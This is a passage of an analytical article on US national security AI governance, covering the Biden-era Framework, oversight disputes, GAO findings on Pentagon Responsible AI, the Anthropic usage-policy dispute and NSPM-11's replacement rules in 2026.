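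Department heads also had to establish or update their data policies by 21 July 2025. The policies had to cover matters such as the quality of training data, standards for auditing AI, and automated decisions on critical missions. They also had to cover what to do with a model after an agency discovered that some of its training data were inaccurate, too sensitive or improperly obtained. This is difficult because deleting intercepted messages from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The Framework did not specify whether agencies should retrain, delete or keep such models. Agencies had to start assessing data for each high-impact use three months before the July deadline, so they may have done their first assessments under older policies.

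The fourth pillar, on training and accountability, set no deadlines. Agencies had to create standard training for AI developers, operators and supervisors, people who relied on AI outputs, privacy officers, and the officials who approved systems. They also had to specify who assessed each kind of risk, how they would hold staff accountable, and how they would report, investigate and correct misuse.

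Agencies were to update their whistleblower procedures so that anyone who used AI in national security systems, or otherwise for military or intelligence purposes, could report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety to an oversight official. NSM-25 had asked for protections covering the development of AI as well as its use, but the Framework's provision mentioned only personnel who used it. An engineer who had built a faulty tool but did not operate it could not be sure of being covered. A separate passage let oversight officials handle concerns confidentially, except in cases of "significant misconduct", including violations of law. This may have meant only that officials could not keep such misconduct to themselves, but employees could also have read it to mean that the person reporting it might lose confidentiality.

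Outsiders could see only a small part of all this:

| Record | Who received it | What agencies had to make public |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of high-impact uses | National Security Adviser | Nothing |
| Independent evaluations | AI Governance Board | Nothing |
| Waivers | Agency leadership, department head and National Security Adviser | Yearly totals |
| Oversight officials' annual report | Head of the agency, at least | As much as secrecy rules and the law allowed |
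| Categories that departments added to the lists of uses | National Security Adviser | The unclassified entries |
| Departments' guidance under NSM-25 | National Security Adviser, before issue | As much as was feasible and appropriate |

The oversight officials' reports were potentially the most informative. Civil liberties and privacy officers had to include every waiver, with its scope, justification and evidence, in the reports they already made under the 2007 statute, subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods. Patel called this "potentially important" but warned that such reports had often contained little detail, perhaps because agency leaders had vetted them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, also noted in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) that the Framework gave few details about what public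 reports had to contain.

### The dispute over internal oversight

Most critics accepted that the practices were sensible but objected mainly that nobody outside the executive branch had to check whether agencies followed them. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote in Just Security that it would be a problem if intelligence agencies both oversaw waivers and judged their own compliance. She welcomed the whistleblower protections but thought them "hardly a substitute for proper oversight". Ashley Deeks, the former legal adviser who had proposed joint reviews of high-impact operations, described AI in this field as a "double black box", because agencies would use opaque algorithms inside secret operations. She noted that NSM-25 did not require agencies to report anything to Congress.

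The Framework went slightly further than NSM-25 in this respect. The 2007 statute requires civil liberties officers to send their reports to congressional committees and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Including waivers in those reports therefore gave outsiders some information about the waivers. But the Framework never mentioned the board, as Toomey complained.

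Patel based her doubts about internal offices on the record of the civil liberties and privacy offices at the Department of Homeland Security. She wrote that they had consistently failed to stop abuses, including religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists, because they had weak powers and little support from the department's leaders. In an earlier Just Security article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, she and Toomey had proposed that Congress either expand the oversight board or create a new body for AI. Either body would have full-time members, technical staff and access to models, training data and test results, and could recommend that an agency stop using a system. They acknowledged that the existing board was not equipped for this. It had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of whom it identified as a technologist, and its mandate was limited to counterterrorism.

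*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, added to Sullivan's case for clear rules. It argued that a known procedure for approving risky uses would reassure officials afraid of breaking rules they don't know about. CSIS also regarded the ban on delegation and the annual reviews as protections against excessive waivers. Letting agencies make the decisions also saved time, since a Chief AI Officer could decide on an urgent request within hours. The Trump White House's later complaint was the opposite of the one made by civil-liberties groups. It said in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" on AI.

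The need for speed is a good reason to let agencies decide for themselves whether to use a system, but a much weaker reason to stop outsiders from reviewing that decision later. The oversight board does not approve programmes in advance. It has access to classified information and has published reports on surveillance as sensitive as the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' call records. A similar review of the visa tool a year after its launch need not have delayed the tool's use.

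Such a review would have been most useful where an agency had little reason to correct a mistake itself. An agency has a strong incentive to look for cases where its tool misses a terrorist, because those mistakes hurt the agency too. When the tool flags an innocent applicant, most of the harm falls on the applicant, who may never learn what happened. The Framework required agencies to look for both kinds of error, but it relied largely on their own officials to make sure they looked for the second.

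Congress could have required outside review by law. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks suggested a statute for high-risk national security AI modelled on the one for covert action. The covert action statute requires the President to approve each operation in writing and report it to the congressional intelligence committees.

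## What agencies did, and the replacement of June 2026

The Framework was less than three months old when Trump took office in January 2025. Only one of its main deadlines had passed by then, for appointing Chief AI Officers and setting up governance boards. Agencies had to begin the risk checks in April and update their data policies in July, while the new administration was deciding whether to keep the memorandum behind those rules.

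### A policy under review

Executive Order 14179 put NSM-25 under review without rescinding it or mentioning it by name. In the order, Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any action under Biden's AI order that stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. This left room for measures that did not conflict with the new policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, overstates the order's scope by describing it as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models.

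The Framework therefore still bound agencies, but in the spring of 2025 an official planning a year of tests had to consider that the White House might cancel the requirement before the tests ended.

It is hard to tell from public records how far agencies complied, because they did not have to publish their inventories of high-impact uses. Civilian agencies do publish AI inventories, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excluded national security systems from them and exempted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies altogether. The published lists from Homeland Security, Justice, Energy and State therefore cover only their other systems. For example, Homeland Security could list a chatbot that answers travellers' questions, but not a tool on a classified network that gives travellers threat scores.

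The Framework required agencies to publish yearly waiver totals and unclassified lists of the categories they had added. Neither side cited any such totals or lists when Trump replaced the Framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gave no figures for waivers or delayed projects, and neither did a critical response from the privacy group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how many waivers agencies granted, if any.

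### The evidence from the Department of Defense

More is known about the Department of Defense, because Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied its AI safeguards from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the department's own programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The programme predated the Framework and applied the ethical principles of February 2020. GAO's findings are therefore only indirect evidence about the Framework, but an office that struggled with the programme's checks probably struggled with the Framework's too.

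Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, but they thought the true total was probably higher. The figure was not a count of high-impact uses.

The department had a council where its components were supposed to solve Responsible AI problems together. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of the GAO report, the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Framework's deadlines for the risk checks and the data policies both fell in that period. Officials in four components said they had problems during those months that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own governance structure and had trouble getting information about other components' practices.

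Officials blamed the lapse in the council's meetings on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. The risk management effort may have been work on OMB's rules or on the Framework itself, so the lapse doesn't prove that the department was neglecting the Framework. The council has since resumed meeting, but it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

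GAO also asked ten components about one AI use each, between June and August 2025, when the Framework was in force. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

- four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets;
- four said that their offices had not identified operational risks;
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven expected monitoring.

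The Framework required risk assessments and regular monitoring only for high-impact uses, and the ten systems may not all have been high-impact. Automatic target recognition, one of the uses in the survey, probably would have qualified if commanders relied on it. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Still, some offices could not answer basic questions about their own systems several months after the checks were due to begin.

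Some of the obstacles were practical. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where many national security systems run. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. The Framework had told agencies to get an adequate description of the training data from the supplier in such cases, but they can do so only if the supplier is willing to provide it.

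The office in charge was also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions by February 2026. The ten positions included one for an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In April 2026 they still listed 29 of the programme's 64 lines of work as unfinished. GAO's earlier recommendation that the department set a timetable for defining its AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

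The restructuring followed an August 2025 change in reporting lines for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who oversees AI across the department. The officer had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, but now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who leads the department's development of new technology. This may speed up decisions, but it adds to the tension described earlier, in which the same officials promote AI and check it.

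GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing shortage. The department agreed to both by email.

### A new meaning for "responsible", and the Anthropic dispute

In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force. It also changed the department's definition of Responsible AI, which had referred to what the department did to make its systems trustworthy, such as testing them and training their operators. The strategy added that Responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as GAO quotes it. A usage policy lists what a supplier's customers may not do with its product, so a model could now fall short of the definition because its maker had forbidden some lawful uses.

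A dispute over such limits became public the next month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not drop contract terms that barred the department from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth said only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and he declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Klare says essentially barred the company from federal contracts. Anthropic sued, and on 13 October 2026 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, according to Bot Mutiny.

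The Framework was still in force when the dispute began, but it would not have settled the matter. It left autonomous weapons to the department's directive, which does not ban them, and its lists did not ban mass surveillance as such. The company's terms were stricter than the government's rules on both points.

A good argument for the department's position is that its officials answer to elected leaders, while a company does not. A supplier that could veto a lawful operation would also be a military risk. But few statutes deal specifically with military AI, so "all lawful purposes" leaves many choices to the department. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the dispute left open whether companies, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should draw the line. His essay appears in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets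 Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, with one by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official quoted earlier.

### What NSPM-11 kept and dropped

Trump answered part of that question in NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. He ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company could prevent the use of an AI system that the military depended on, or disable or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The memorandum does not mention usage policies. The words "prevent use" might cover a clause like Anthropic's, but a company could argue that they refer only to blocking the system by technical means.

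Trump also rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly included the Framework, because Biden had ordered the Framework in that memorandum. It is less clear what happened to the rules individual departments had written to carry out the Framework. Trump told agencies to update their policies after the new guidance appeared, which suggests their existing policies stayed in place until then.

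| Subject | The Framework | Public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | No AI to "unlawfully suppress or burden" it | No AI to "censor" it |
| Surveillance | No tracking based solely on the exercise of protected rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| Responsibility | Chief AI Officers, governance boards and oversight officials | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
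| Testing | Required before and during high-impact uses | Required across national security AI, with methods to follow |
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific prohibitions | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A definition and seven listed activities | None |
| Inventory of uses | Every year | None |
| Waivers | To skip a risk check | To keep a supplier |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Directive 3000.09 to be revised |

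The speech rule is broader on its face than the Framework's version, because it lacks the word "unlawfully". Trump did not define "censor", so the rule might cover the security review of intelligence officers' memoirs, which the Framework's version did not. The surveillance rule forbids only what is already unauthorised or illegal, as several of the Framework's prohibitions did. The rule against ideological bias is new.

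Many of the Framework's specific restrictions have no equivalent in the replacement's public text. They include the rules on reading emotions, inferring race or religion from biometrics, estimating civilian casualties, deciding immigration cases and keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions. Other rules may still restrict some of these uses. For casualty estimation, the Department of Defense still has the ethical principles that the Framework had turned into conditions. An immigration agency that wanted AI to make final asylum decisions would still have to obey immigration law, but no longer a specific presidential ban.

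The change in waivers shows how priorities shifted. The Framework's waivers let agencies skip risk checks. Under NSPM-11, an agency head can allow work to continue for up to a year with a company whose contract the agency would otherwise have to end. The agency head must report the exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

EPIC objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects noncitizens. Biden's 2023 order had used the wider term "United States persons". The narrower term doesn't change whom the Constitution protects, but it can affect whom officials think about when they check a system.

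### The rules that were to follow

Trump left the detail to later documents. A governance policy for AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements", was to replace most of the Framework by 3 September 2026. He assigned the policy to the director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that he re-established that June (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). A classified annex and a revised directive on autonomous weapons were due on the same day. A joint strategy for AI risk management was due a month later, as were standard testing methods.

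No governance policy or revised text of the directive appeared to be public by early December 2026. Officials may have finished either document without releasing it, and the annex is secret. The rescission took effect immediately, so unless officials issued the new policy privately, agencies have had no presidential list of high-impact uses since June.

Trump said the new policy should be as consistent as appropriate with OMB's M-25-21, the memorandum on civilian AI. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, critical infrastructure or classified information. The memorandum lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including risk assessments of foreigners seeking entry, the use of attack or active defence measures that could seriously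 injure people, and limits on the reach of protected speech. An agency can conclude that a listed use is not high-impact, but must put its reasons in writing.

For each high-impact use, an agency has to:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, with an independent review and the signature of the person accepting the risk;
- monitor the system afterwards;
- train its operators;
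- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer people timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If the national security policy copied these rules, it would be stricter than the Framework in some ways. The visa applicant in the earlier example might be able to appeal. Agencies would have to stop using a system that did not comply, and would normally publish a summary of each waiver instead of a yearly total.

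It would be weaker in other ways. M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses. Its presumption applies only where AI is a principal basis for a decision, while the Framework's presumption also applied where AI "significantly influences" one. Small pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer approves them. The presumption's list of uses also omits nuclear decisions and intelligence reports written by AI, because OMB wrote it for civilian work.

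M-25-21 exempts intelligence agencies from its rules on high-impact AI, and exempts both them and the Department of Defense from its inventory requirement. These exemptions matter most because, if officials carried them into the new policy, it would have little effect on the agencies that use most national security AI. The phrase "to the extent appropriate" lets officials copy or drop the exemptions.

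### Autonomous weapons

Trump gave the Department of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, questioned the pace in a letter to Hegseth. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then stop letting American forces use their bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked whether the department had assessed that possibility and what safeguards it planned.

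Horowitz wrote that an update to the directive was already expected and made sense given how fast the technology had changed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of starting again. Even if the department publishes the new text, outsiders will find it hard to judge the result because the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

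### Competing readings

The White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and made agencies too dependent on single suppliers. The twelve practices for each high-impact use plausibly slowed some projects, but the White House gave no examples. The complaint about suppliers fits the Framework poorly, since none of its four pillars dealt with how many companies an agency bought from.

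EPIC said guardrails had been removed with nothing comparable in their place. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from governance to speed. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more favourable and welcomed the plans to update military AI policies and recruit technical staff.

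Klare thought NSPM-11 was a move towards caution, citing its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance. He was comparing it with Trump's earlier directives, which had treated regulation mainly as an obstacle, while EPIC was comparing it with Biden's rules. Both can be right, since the memorandum includes more safeguards than Trump's 2025 AI policy but fewer specific ones than the Framework.

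Horowitz found "more continuity than change", because both presidents wanted humans to remain accountable for AI. That is a fair description of the principles but a less convincing one of the procedures, because a commander can be accountable for a system without listing it in an inventory or having it independently evaluated. Horowitz also doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out the policy.

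Nguyen read the memorandum as a plan for governing technology that the government buys but cannot build. Officials would write requirements for reliability and control into contracts, test the models themselves, and use several suppliers so that none became indispensable. This could work well when a model fails or a company changes it without warning. It does much less to protect the people the government uses these systems on. For example, a contract can require a face-recognition tool to be accurate without settling whose faces the agency may search for.

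Nguyen wanted Congress to make that kind of decision and write the memorandum's main safeguards into law. Congress had already passed two provisions on AI in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. Section 1533 requires the Department of Defense to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models, and section 1535 creates a steering committee to study advanced AI and plan for its use and risks. Trump withdrew NSM-25 by memorandum, but a President cannot withdraw a statute that way. Both provisions apply only to the Department of Defense, leave the work to the department itself, and do not prohibit any use of AI. A Senate panel has since approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).
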